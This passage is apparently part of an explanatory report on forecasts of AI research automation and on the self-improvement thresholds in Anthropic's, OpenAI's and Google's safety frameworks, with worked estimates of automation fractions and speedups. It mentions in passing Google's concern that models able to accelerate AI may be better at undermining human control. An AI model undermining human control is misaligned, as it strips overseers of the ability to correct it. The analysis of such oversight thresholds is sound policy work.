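The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced these calculations. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It also adds experiment compute as an input and renames the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift".

The model's main early milestone is now the "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff but does not have to be as efficient as the superhuman coder. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher is also less demanding. The AI must match the judgement of the company's best researchers, but it no longer has to be 30 times faster or more numerous. The old 25x figure therefore does not apply to the new milestone of the same name.

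The modellers also corrected two mistakes in their earlier forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The forecast had treated software progress as if it never got harder, so a lasting 2x uplift would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. It had also overstated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder existed, partly because of a bug in how it interpolated between the present and that milestone.

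With Lifland's median inputs, these and other changes moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The smaller effect of early automation accounts for about two of the five years. Adding experiment compute, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and revising other inputs each account for about one year.

Progress after the superhuman coder also became slower in the median case, though the model gives a 38% chance that it will be at least as fast as the AI 2027 median. In Lifland's version, superintelligence follows the automated coder within one year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on the timing of early milestones.

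### The 2026 updates

The forecasters moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but found a better way to estimate them. They now give most weight to "coding uplift", the speedup that AI gives a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2x, expected the amount above 1x to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20x. For that amount to grow from 1 to 19 would take 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, putting the automated coder in spring 2028. The update also added the time a developer needs to train a new model before benefiting from new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs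 less likely.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They conclude that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

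These sources use the same kind of number for quite different things:

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100x for the superhuman coder's coding | Speed on one task |
| 2x coding uplift in August 2026 | Speed across an engineer's coding work |
| 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x in AI 2027 | Software multiplier |
| About 5x in the interviews about AI copies | Overall multiplier |
| About 2x at Anthropic | Overall multiplier from all causes, compared with the historical rate |
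| 1.7x at Anthropic | Overall multiplier from AI alone |

Comparing the 1.7x at Anthropic directly with the 5x for a superhuman coder would therefore make Anthropic look further behind than it is. With c at 0.5, an overall 1.7x requires a software multiplier of (1.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2.4x, almost half of 5x. With a at 0.6, reaching that 2.4x would take more than four times the research labour.

### Disputes over the estimates

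The very large multipliers are the hardest to believe. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a 2,500x speedup would require with a limited supply of chips. A company might choose experiments that are 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less compute per experiment. Together these gains multiply to 2,500, but each would be a remarkable achievement.

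Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that judgement varies widely even among top researchers and shows no sign of levelling off, so AI could go far beyond the human range. They guess that better choice of experiments alone could eventually give a multiplier of 1,000x or more. They say they are very uncertain where the multiplier would stop rising, but that their scenario would unfold in much the same way if it stopped at 1,000x. That is reasonable, because the scenario's main events do not depend on the final figure. The survey of eight people still cannot show how much improvement is possible beyond the best human.

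Another objection relies on the 1/(1 − f) limit. If gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot shorten it, research can never go more than 10 times faster. The forecasters answer that AI can also change which work is worth doing. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot shorten that half, progress can more than double if AI picks much better experiments. This is a good answer for research judgement, but it gives less support to the 5x figure for the superhuman coder, which mainly makes existing experiments quicker and cheaper to run.

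In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue for large speedups by imagining an AI company with the same total compute as today's companies but far fewer researchers and much less time. They say that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress than today's companies should expect one with a very large number of automated researchers to make much more. The conclusion follows if *a* stays roughly constant. If *a* falls as chips become the scarcer input, losing researchers could slow a company's progress much more than gaining them would speed it up.

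METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the AI Futures Model depended too much on time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Changing one assumption about how quickly time horizons will grow could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper suggests using uplift instead, and the forecasters did so in August. But uplift is harder to measure, and much of the available evidence is engineers' own reports of their productivity.

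AI 2027's predictions about uplift looked poor for much of 2026. Second Thoughts noted that, by the forecasters' own scoring, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point. The forecasters' side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Lifland and colleagues also explained that part of the shortfall came from lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

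METR's estimate for Anthropic then placed actual progress ahead of the scenario rather than behind it. The forecasters' November revision depends heavily on that one estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the public version, so outsiders cannot check most of it.

Evidence from other companies points to slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's tests imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either predicted. Naam makes little use of Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. His evidence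 is also about the length of tasks AI can do, not how much AI speeds up work. A company could gain a lot of labour from AI that does many short tasks, provided that people do not spend the time saved on checking and coordinating them.

Even some readers who accept METR's estimate think the new dates are too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

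## Thresholds set by whether AI can replace researchers

Each of the three safety frameworks includes a replacement threshold close to the forecasters' superhuman AI researcher. Although these thresholds sound alike, a single model could cross one company's but not another's, often because of how much the model costs to run.

### What the developers wrote

In version 2.1 of its policy, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The higher one, AI R&D-5, concerned the pace of progress. Anthropic also set a checkpoint below both levels: the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model could not do those tasks, Anthropic considered both levels ruled out.

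Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, has one AI research threshold, which Anthropic can meet in either of two ways. The first is for its models to become good enough to replace every research scientist and research engineer it employs, at a cost that Anthropic considers competitive, which it defines as within a factor of 5. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which was the basis for the company's announcement in November that it had met the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was considering a further update to keep people in control of how it develops frontier models.

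Google's replacement threshold is "ML R&D automation level 1", in version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026. A model reaches it if it can take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

OpenAI defines two relevant levels in version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what the same researchers could do in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, indicated by either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" (leading indicator) or a large and lasting increase in the pace of progress (lagging indicator).

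OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, which may change this wording. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which describes preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in cybersecurity and that model's predecessor High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

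The table compares the thresholds on the points that most affect when a model would cross them.

| Threshold | Who is replaced | Cost limit | What counts | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 (Anthropic, retired) | An entry-level remote researcher | None stated | Ability | Anthropic |
| Staff condition (Anthropic) | All research scientists and research engineers | Within a factor of 5 | Ability | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
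| Automation level 1 (Google) | Any team working to improve AI capabilities | About the same as people | Ability | Google's internal governance bodies |
| High (OpenAI) | Nobody; every researcher gains an assistant | None stated | Impact on researchers | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Leading indicator for Critical (OpenAI) | A research scientist | None stated | Ability | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

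### Who is replaced

Google's phrase "any team" could mean that AI can replace every team, or that it can replace at least one, perhaps a small team that prepares training data. Google's reason for the threshold supports the first, stricter reading. Google warns that someone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond the other levels in Google's framework. A model that could only prepare training data would not pose that danger.

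Anthropic's staff condition is clearer about who is replaced, because it names two jobs, research scientist and engineer, and covers everyone who holds them. It omits executives who decide which large projects to fund, and staff who buy chips or run data centres. AI could therefore replace all the scientists and engineers while people still chose the company's overall direction.

OpenAI describes its Critical threshold as fully automated research, which implies a high standard, but it does not say which scientists a superhuman research scientist agent must surpass. Surpassing the company's median scientist would require much less capability than surpassing the best scientist in the world.

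### Ability and use

All the thresholds except OpenAI's High depend on what a model could do. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for instance, a new model does no work on its successors, but its abilities would still count towards the staff condition. High depends on the model's "impact", which is hard to judge when researchers are not using the model. OpenAI could estimate the impact from tests, but a model that scores well may not speed up research.

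To judge whether a model can do a research team's work, Google may use its own record of speeding up research with AI as evidence, alongside tests of the model. For most dangers, a company has to allow for outsiders who might work harder than its own testers to draw out what a model can do. But Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. If its researchers have tried hard to hand over a team's work to a model and failed, that is good evidence that the model cannot do it yet.

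### Who decides

Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

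Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a model that it considers past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The weakness of this rule is that Anthropic does not have to commission a review if it wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold. The trust can still request one, and METR's review in November shows that outsiders can examine whether a model has passed the threshold before a review is required. METR worked from a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's published review, but METR could disclose that information had been removed.

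OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders who review test results and other evidence, makes the first judgement. Senior leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company certifies itself. It points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document published with that model.

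The critique proposes that OpenAI halt once AI can complete half of the tasks that take people two months, with an independent body judging the result. Two working months is about 340 hours, at least 40 times the length of the tasks in Anthropic's old checkpoint. Outsiders could run this test without seeing a company's internal records, which is an advantage. But task length does not measure how much the AI costs or whether it can choose what to research, so the test could give quite a different result from the threshold it would replace.

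The burden of proof has also shifted at Anthropic. Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold only if it determines that one of the conditions holds. The old rule would bring stronger safeguards sooner when evidence is unclear, because Anthropic would have treated a model that might be able to replace an entry-level researcher as able to do so.

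### Where the thresholds fall on the automation fraction

None of the frameworks gives a value of f, but the hypothetical research team from earlier allows rough estimates. The team works 100 hours a week. The six routine tasks take 40 of those hours and account for 20% of the team's pay, diagnosing failed training runs takes 20 hours and accounts for 22%, and designing experiments takes 16 hours and accounts for 20%.

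An entry-level researcher would do the routine tasks and at least some of the diagnosis. If AI R&D-4 meant automating the routine tasks and half of the diagnosis, f would be 31% by value and 50% by hours. If it also meant automating the rest of the diagnosis and half of the experiment design, f would be 52% by value and 68% by hours. At AI R&D-4, f is therefore between about 30% and 70%, so automating all of a junior researcher's job would still leave much of a company's research unautomated.

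High is defined as a gain in labour, so f has to be calculated from the size of that gain. Suppose each of the team's researchers receives a full-time engineering assistant, doubling the available hours from 100 to 200 a week. If the assistants can help with both the routine tasks and the diagnosis, they are fully occupied, so the team completes twice as much research and the assistants do half of the total work. If they can help only with the routine tasks, researchers still spend 60 hours on research that used to take them 100. The team then completes 100/60 = 1.67 times as much, and the assistants do 40% of the total work.

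If extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another, High therefore corresponds to a labour multiplier of about 1.67x to 2x and an f of 40% to 50%. If it can, a smaller f would give the same gain. At Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5 and with unlimited AI labour, AI would need to take over only 16% to 21% of the work. A reasonable range of f for High is 15% to 50%.

If a is 0.6 and compute provides half of normal progress, as assumed earlier, AI at the High threshold would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The threshold comes well before research is fully automated. If coding takes up half of research work, the top of High's range is close to the AI Futures Project's automated coder, which can do all of a company's coding.

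The remaining three thresholds fall near 100%. Anthropic's staff condition covers everything that research scientists and engineers do, including choosing research directions. If executives make a quarter of those choices, the hypothetical team's f would be 97% by hours and 95% by value. Google's level 1 could also fall slightly below 100% on the stricter reading of "any team", since people might still divide money and chips among the teams. On the looser reading, a model might qualify at around 50% if the one team it could replace did mostly routine work. OpenAI's leading indicator belongs near 100% because OpenAI uses it as a sign of fully automated research.

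| Threshold | Estimated f | Nearest milestone in a takeoff model |
|---|---:|---|
| High (OpenAI) | 15–50% | Between Davidson's 20% starting point and the automated coder |
| AI R&D-4 (Anthropic, retired) | 30–70% | Around the automated coder, but with some research judgement |
| Staff condition (Anthropic) | 95–100% | Superhuman AI researcher, as defined in December 2025 |
| Automation level 1 (Google) | 95–100%, or from about 50% on the looser reading | Davidson's full automation of research |
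| Leading indicator for Critical (OpenAI) | 95–100% | Superhuman AI researcher |

Anthropic's staff condition fits the December 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher better than the original one. AI that substitutes for the entire staff has to match the company's best researchers as well as its average ones, and the newer definition requires the same. The original AI 2027 definition also required 30 copies per researcher, each 30 times as fast, which amounts to at least 900 times the staff's working time. Anthropic's condition, by contrast, allows AI that costs more than the people it replaces.

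### AI that cannot choose research directions

An AI that can do 95% of research tasks but still needs people to choose what to study would not meet Anthropic's staff condition, because choosing directions is part of a research scientist's job. It would presumably fall short of OpenAI's leading indicator for the same reason. Whether it would meet Google's threshold depends on whether Google's teams choose their own directions or are assigned them.

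Progress could nonetheless be much faster. The 1/(1 − f) limit allows up to 20 times as much research labour. If a is 0.6, algorithms would improve 20^0.6 = 6 times as fast, and overall progress would be 3.5 times as fast. In the hypothetical team, choosing what to study takes 12% of the hours instead of 5%, so the limit is about 8 times as much research labour, and overall progress would be about 2.3 times as fast.

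Both figures probably overstate the gain, because people would have to choose directions many times as often and might choose worse. But even the lower figure is more than a doubling, which explains why Anthropic and OpenAI pair their replacement thresholds with conditions based on the pace of progress. The model would easily meet OpenAI's High threshold, and it would have met AI R&D-4, because entry-level researchers rarely set a company's direction.

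### AI that costs ten times as much

An AI system that could do everything the research staff can, but at ten times the cost, would exceed Anthropic's limit of five times and would not meet Google's requirement of similar cost. It could still qualify under OpenAI's leading indicator, which has no cost limit, if it were also good enough to count as superhuman.

There is a good reason for a cost limit. AI that costs far more than people adds little to a company's research labour unless the company can afford to run a great deal of it. If the company keeps its staff, and AI labour can fully replace theirs, the gain is:

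labour multiplier = 1 + B/p

B is the company's spending on AI labour as a multiple of its research payroll, and p is the cost of AI labour relative to the same work by people. If the company spends as much on AI labour as on its researchers, B is 1. It then gets only 1.1 times its original research labour if AI costs ten times as much as people for the same work, 1.2 times if AI costs five times as much, and twice as much if the costs are equal.

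However, the limit compares the cost of AI with researchers' salaries, and a company's budget for chips may be many times its research payroll. If a company spent 20 times its research payroll on AI that cost ten times as much as people for the same work, it would still triple its research labour. By the earlier formulas, this would make overall progress nearly 1.5 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the AI ran on chips the company would otherwise have used for experiments. But a company with enough chips could still speed up its research considerably using AI that doesn't meet Anthropic's and Google's replacement thresholds.

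The threshold that requires AI to cost no more than people could also be met years after Anthropic's, which allows AI to cost five times as much. Running costs would have to halve about 2.3 times to fall from Anthropic's limit to the cost of people. If they halved every 9 to 16 months, the rate at which algorithms cut compute needs in the studies cited in *GATE*, this would take 21 to 37 months. The true delay would probably be shorter, because AI that can do all of a company's research can also work on making itself cheaper.

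### A workforce that can be copied

In the opposite case, AI can replace the whole research staff, and the developer can afford to run a hundred such workforces at once. This AI would meet Anthropic's staff condition and Google's level 1, but it would also meet them if the developer could afford only one workforce. It is less clear whether the AI would meet OpenAI's leading indicator, because the individual copies might not be superhuman, even though a hundred workforces together would produce far more than any human team.

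If AI does only the work of the existing research staff and the people leave, research labour does not increase. If it does the work of a hundred such staffs, algorithms would improve about 16 times as fast with a at 0.6, and overall progress would be about 8 times as fast. With the exponent of 0.32 for headcount implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, algorithms would improve 4.4 times as fast and overall progress would be 2.7 times as fast. So if a company announced that it had met one of these replacement thresholds, outsiders would not know whether its research had barely changed pace or was moving several times faster.

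A generous cost limit helps here because a model can cross the threshold before the developer can run many copies. A company that can spend 20 times its research payroll on AI can afford a hundred AI workforces only when each costs a fifth as much as the staff. Costs would have to fall 25-fold from Anthropic's limit, or about 4.6 halvings. At 9 to 16 months per halving, this would take three and a half to six years. The warning time would be much shorter if running costs fell faster or the first automated researchers improved efficiency quickly.

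### Which threshold comes first

Of the thresholds still in force, AI will almost certainly reach High first, because it can do so by helping researchers with routine work. OpenAI intends High to come early. It describes the threshold as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety investments it will need at Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the threshold is not too high, since models below it are not frightening in this category.

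AI could have reached AI R&D-4 at about the same time. The threshold required less skill than the assistant described in High but would have been harder to meet in one respect, because AI had to do every part of the job. By dropping it, Anthropic lost its only replacement threshold below about 95% automation, and must now rely on the pace of progress alone for warning before that point. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections.

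The order of the other thresholds depends on whether skill or cost is the last obstacle. If AI becomes skilled enough while it is still expensive, OpenAI's leading indicator could come first, followed by Anthropic's staff condition and then Google's level 1. If AI is already cheap when it matches the staff, it would reach Anthropic's and Google's thresholds at about the same time, and OpenAI's later if "superhuman" means better than the best scientists. Google's would come earlier on the looser reading of "any team".

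Anthropic's Amodei said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without people, which implies that Anthropic had not met its staff condition. OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Thresholds near 100% give little warning of faster progress. At 90% automation, the strict limit already allows ten times as much research labour, which would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast under the same assumptions. A developer that waited for AI to replace its whole research staff before strengthening its safeguards would start that work when progress was already much faster than when it built its earlier safeguards.

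## Thresholds set by how fast AI progress becomes

An acceleration threshold depends on the pace of AI progress, so a developer can cross one while people still do part of the research. To apply it, the developer has to choose a baseline pace and judge how much of any speedup came from AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made different choices here, and Anthropic has changed its choices three times since March 2025.

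### What the developers wrote

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy defined the threshold AI R&D-5 as "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". AI would reach the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow about 1,000x in a single year. Anthropic roughly estimated that this compute grew about 35x a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is 35² = 1,225x, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x.

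The 35x figure was the product of three estimates: 4.2x a year from more training compute, 2.8x from more efficient algorithms, and 3x from improvements made after a model's main training. Anthropic called the last estimate informal, and the threshold was sensitive to it. If those improvements had contributed 2x a year instead of 3x, doubling the pace would have meant growth of about 550x a year.

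Anthropic dropped the numbers in version 3.0, in February 2026. A model would cross the threshold if Anthropic determined that it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The policy kept the same baseline period but no longer specified a unit of progress.

Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic also changed the baseline. It would now look for "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities that it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to AI research. It also had to be plausible that much of the doubling came from automated research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity. The trend had to be one that "could lead to even greater acceleration". These changes replaced a record of past progress with an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and the two baselines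 can give opposite results, although Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarification.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps that comparison and also requires progress to be twice as fast as "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three model generations. The trend must now be one that "seems likely to" bring further acceleration, not just one that could. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. As before, Anthropic can rely on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

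OpenAI's acceleration threshold is the lagging indicator for its Critical level. A model meets it by "causing a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and doing so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight to catch them.

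The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or "several months" and gives no way to compare releases. These omissions are serious because a company can release the same gain as one large update or three small ones. The critique also estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the indicator takes effect. At five times the 2024 pace, that much progress would take about seven months. If OpenAI counted three months as "several", 15 months' worth could accumulate.

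A model reaches Google's threshold, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google used this wording in September 2025 and kept it in April 2026. The definition includes no number for the acceleration and does not specify which years count as historical. In the 2025 edition, Google explained that models able to speed up AI progress may be better at undermining human control, and that developers may have more reason to deploy them widely despite the risk.

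| Threshold | Speed required | Compared with | Role of AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-5 (Anthropic, March 2025) | 2x | Average for 2018–2024 | Able to cause the speedup | Observed or projected |
| Version 3.0 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 2x | 2018–2024 | A model could cause it | Anthropic's judgement |
| Version 3.1 (Anthropic, April 2026) | 2x | Expected progress without AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | Observed or expected |
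| Version 3.4 (Anthropic, July 2026) | 2x | Expected progress without AI, and the fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly | Plausibly a substantial cause | Observed or expected |
| Lagging indicator for Critical (OpenAI) | 5x | 2024 | The model causes it | Sustained for several months |
| Acceleration level 1 (Google) | "Substantially" faster | Unspecified historical rates | The model's use causes it | Observed |

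### Whose progress counts

Under AI R&D-5, Anthropic measured the world's most capable model, so a rival's rapid advance could have met the numerical test even if Anthropic's own research had not sped up. The acceleration condition in version 3.4 refers only to "the pace of AI progress", so it is unclear whether Anthropic would count a speedup at another company. This matters because companies may automate their research at different times.

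It is also hard to attribute a speedup to a particular model. A company's pace in any month reflects several models, some of which it may since have replaced. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into its researchers' workflows more than from any one model. Google's threshold also requires that the company has already used the model and that progress has sped up as a result. A new model that is better at research than its predecessor would not meet the threshold on its first day, even if the predecessor had met it. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by using the words "observe or expect", but this means relying on a forecast.

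### From a faster pace to more research labour

If progress without AI would have stayed at the baseline rate, Anthropic's doubling corresponds to an overall multiplier, m, of 2, and OpenAI's fivefold pace corresponds to an m of 5.

In Anthropic's example of a doubling, effective compute grows 81x in a year instead of the usual 9x. The usual 9x is 3x from compute multiplied by 3x from algorithms. If AI does not change how fast compute grows, compute still supplies 3x, so algorithms must supply the other 27x. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year (3 × 3 × 3), or a software multiplier of 3x.

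At five times the normal pace, effective compute would grow about 59,000x (9⁵) in a year. Physical compute again supplies 3x, leaving about 20,000x for algorithms. That equals nine normal years of algorithmic progress in one year, or a software multiplier of 9x.

Suppose that software progress rises as the square root of research labour (a = 0.5). Doubling the pace of AI progress, which takes a 3x software multiplier, then requires 9 times the labour. Multiplying the pace by five takes a 9x software multiplier and 81 times the labour. In the limiting case, where tasks cannot replace one another, AI must take over at least 1 − 1/9 = 89% of research to double the pace and 1 − 1/81 = 99% to multiply it by five. If scarce compute did not hold researchers back at all (a = 1), the figures would be 67% and 89%.

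The next table varies both assumptions. It is illustrative, because nobody has a good measurement of *a* and compute's share of progress changes over time.

| Compute's share of normal progress (c) | Response to labour (a) | Software multiplier for 2x | Labour for 2x | f for 2x | Software multiplier for 5x | Labour for 5x | f for 5x |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 1 | 2.7x | 2.7x | 63% | 7.7x | 7.7x | 87% |
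| 40% | 0.5 | 2.7x | 7.1x | 86% | 7.7x | 59x | 98% |
| 50% | 1 | 3x | 3x | 67% | 9x | 9x | 89% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 3x | 6.2x | 84% | 9x | 39x | 97% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 3x | 9x | 89% | 9x | 81x | 99% |
| 70% | 1 | 4.3x | 4.3x | 77% | 14x | 14x | 93% |
| 70% | 0.5 | 4.3x | 19x | 95% | 14x | 205x | 99.5% |

The 40% rows match the baseline from version 2.1, in which compute accounted for about 40% of growth on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's older and newer examples therefore lead to similar software multipliers, 2.7x and 3x, although their headline figures of 1,000x and 81x differ greatly. A developer still has to avoid mixing the two examples, because a year of 81x growth would be twice as fast as the 9x baseline but only about 1.2 times as fast as the 35x baseline, partly because the 35x includes improvements made after a model's main training.

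The automation fractions would be lower if tasks could partly replace one another. Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5. At that value, if AI labour is unlimited and compute provides half of normal progress, AI could double the pace by taking over 52% of research when a is 0.5, or 31% when a is 1. Reaching five times the normal pace would require 77% or 52%, respectively. A developer therefore cannot tell from f alone whether it has doubled its pace.

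The order of the thresholds is more certain than their exact positions. Under nearly all of these assumptions, AI doubles the pace of progress before it can replace the whole research staff, which is the other way to meet Anthropic's threshold. AI 2027 also supports this order. It gives a superhuman coder a software multiplier of 5x, so a company would double its overall pace before reaching that milestone. OpenAI's 9x threshold falls between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, which has a multiplier of 25x.

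OpenAI's figure is harder to convert, because the calculation assumes that compute contributed half of the improvement from o1 to o3. If better algorithms had produced all of it, a software multiplier of 5x would be enough, which at a = 0.5 takes 25 times the labour and an f of 96%. If compute contributed more than half, AI would have to speed up software by more than 9x. Each new model also takes time to train and test, so OpenAI might have to work on several generations at once to release one every four weeks.

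Converting Google's threshold requires choosing a meaning for "substantially". If it means 1.5 times the historical rate, the software multiplier is 2x with c at 0.5. In the limiting case, AI would then have to take over 75% of research at a = 0.5, or 50% at a = 1. If 1.25 times is enough, the shares fall to 56% and 33%. Google could therefore reach its threshold well before Anthropic reaches its own, or at the same time, depending on what Google's staff consider substantial.

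### Faster than before, or faster than without AI

The conversions above assume that progress without AI would have continued at its old rate. When that is wrong, "twice as fast" can mean two different things. The observed speedup compares the current pace with an earlier one, while the counterfactual speedup compares it with what the pace would be now if AI did not contribute to research. Takeoff models generally use the counterfactual speedup, as AI 2027 does for its multipliers.

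A company can observe its past pace of progress, but it has to estimate what the pace would have been without AI, because its staff numbers, chip supply and the difficulty of finding new ideas all change from year to year.

The table below applies three baselines to a company whose effective compute used to grow 9x a year, with compute and algorithms each contributing 3x. The speedups compare growth on a logarithmic scale, so 9x a year is twice as fast as 3x. The last three columns show only whether the company has doubled its pace by each standard, not whether it meets the requirements about causes and trends.

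| Situation | Growth without AI | Growth with AI | Observed speedup | Counterfactual speedup | Past rate only | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Compute grows as before; AI makes software progress 3x as fast | 9x | 81x | 2x | 2x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute stops growing; AI makes software progress 2x as fast | 3x | 9x | 1x | 2x | No | Yes | No |
| Compute grows 9x a year; AI makes software progress 2x as fast | 27x | 81x | 2x | 1.3x | Yes | No | No |
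| Compute stops growing; AI makes software progress 4x as fast | 3x | 81x | 2x | 4x | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the company buys chips faster, comparing its progress with the past gives a false alarm. Effective compute grows 81x, as in Anthropic's example of a doubling, but it would have grown 27x without AI. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework didn't separately test what caused the growth, so its numerical test could have counted this as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic corrected that in version 3.1.

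The main mismatch between Anthropic's current threshold and the takeoff models arises when compute stops growing. AI can then double progress relative to what it would otherwise have been, while the company only keeps up its old pace. A modeller would report an overall multiplier of 2x, and the company would have met the doubling in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, it would have to make software progress four times as fast to cross the threshold, compared with three times if compute had kept growing.

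METR's November estimate for Anthropic shows a smaller gap in the other direction, with an observed speedup of about 2x but only about 1.7x from AI alone. On these central estimates, Anthropic had roughly doubled its historical pace but not the pace it would have had without AI, and version 3.4 requires both. Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold could still be right, because METR's estimates are uncertain and the announcement relied partly on what Anthropic expected from future models.

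### When AI only offsets a slowdown

In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic says it would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without advanced AI tools. It argues that if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, there may be good reason to expect the current trend to continue.

This argument is reasonable if the slowdown continues to cancel out AI's contribution, but a flat overall pace is weak evidence that it will. Suppose ideas become harder to find, so progress without AI falls by 20% a year. AI multiplies progress by 1.25 in the first year, and the amount above 1 doubles every year. The company's fastest pace before AI contributed significantly was 10 units a year.

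| Year | Progress without AI | Multiplier from AI | Actual progress |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.25x | 10.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.5x | 9.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2x | 10.2 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3x | 12.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5x | 16.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 9x | 23.6 |

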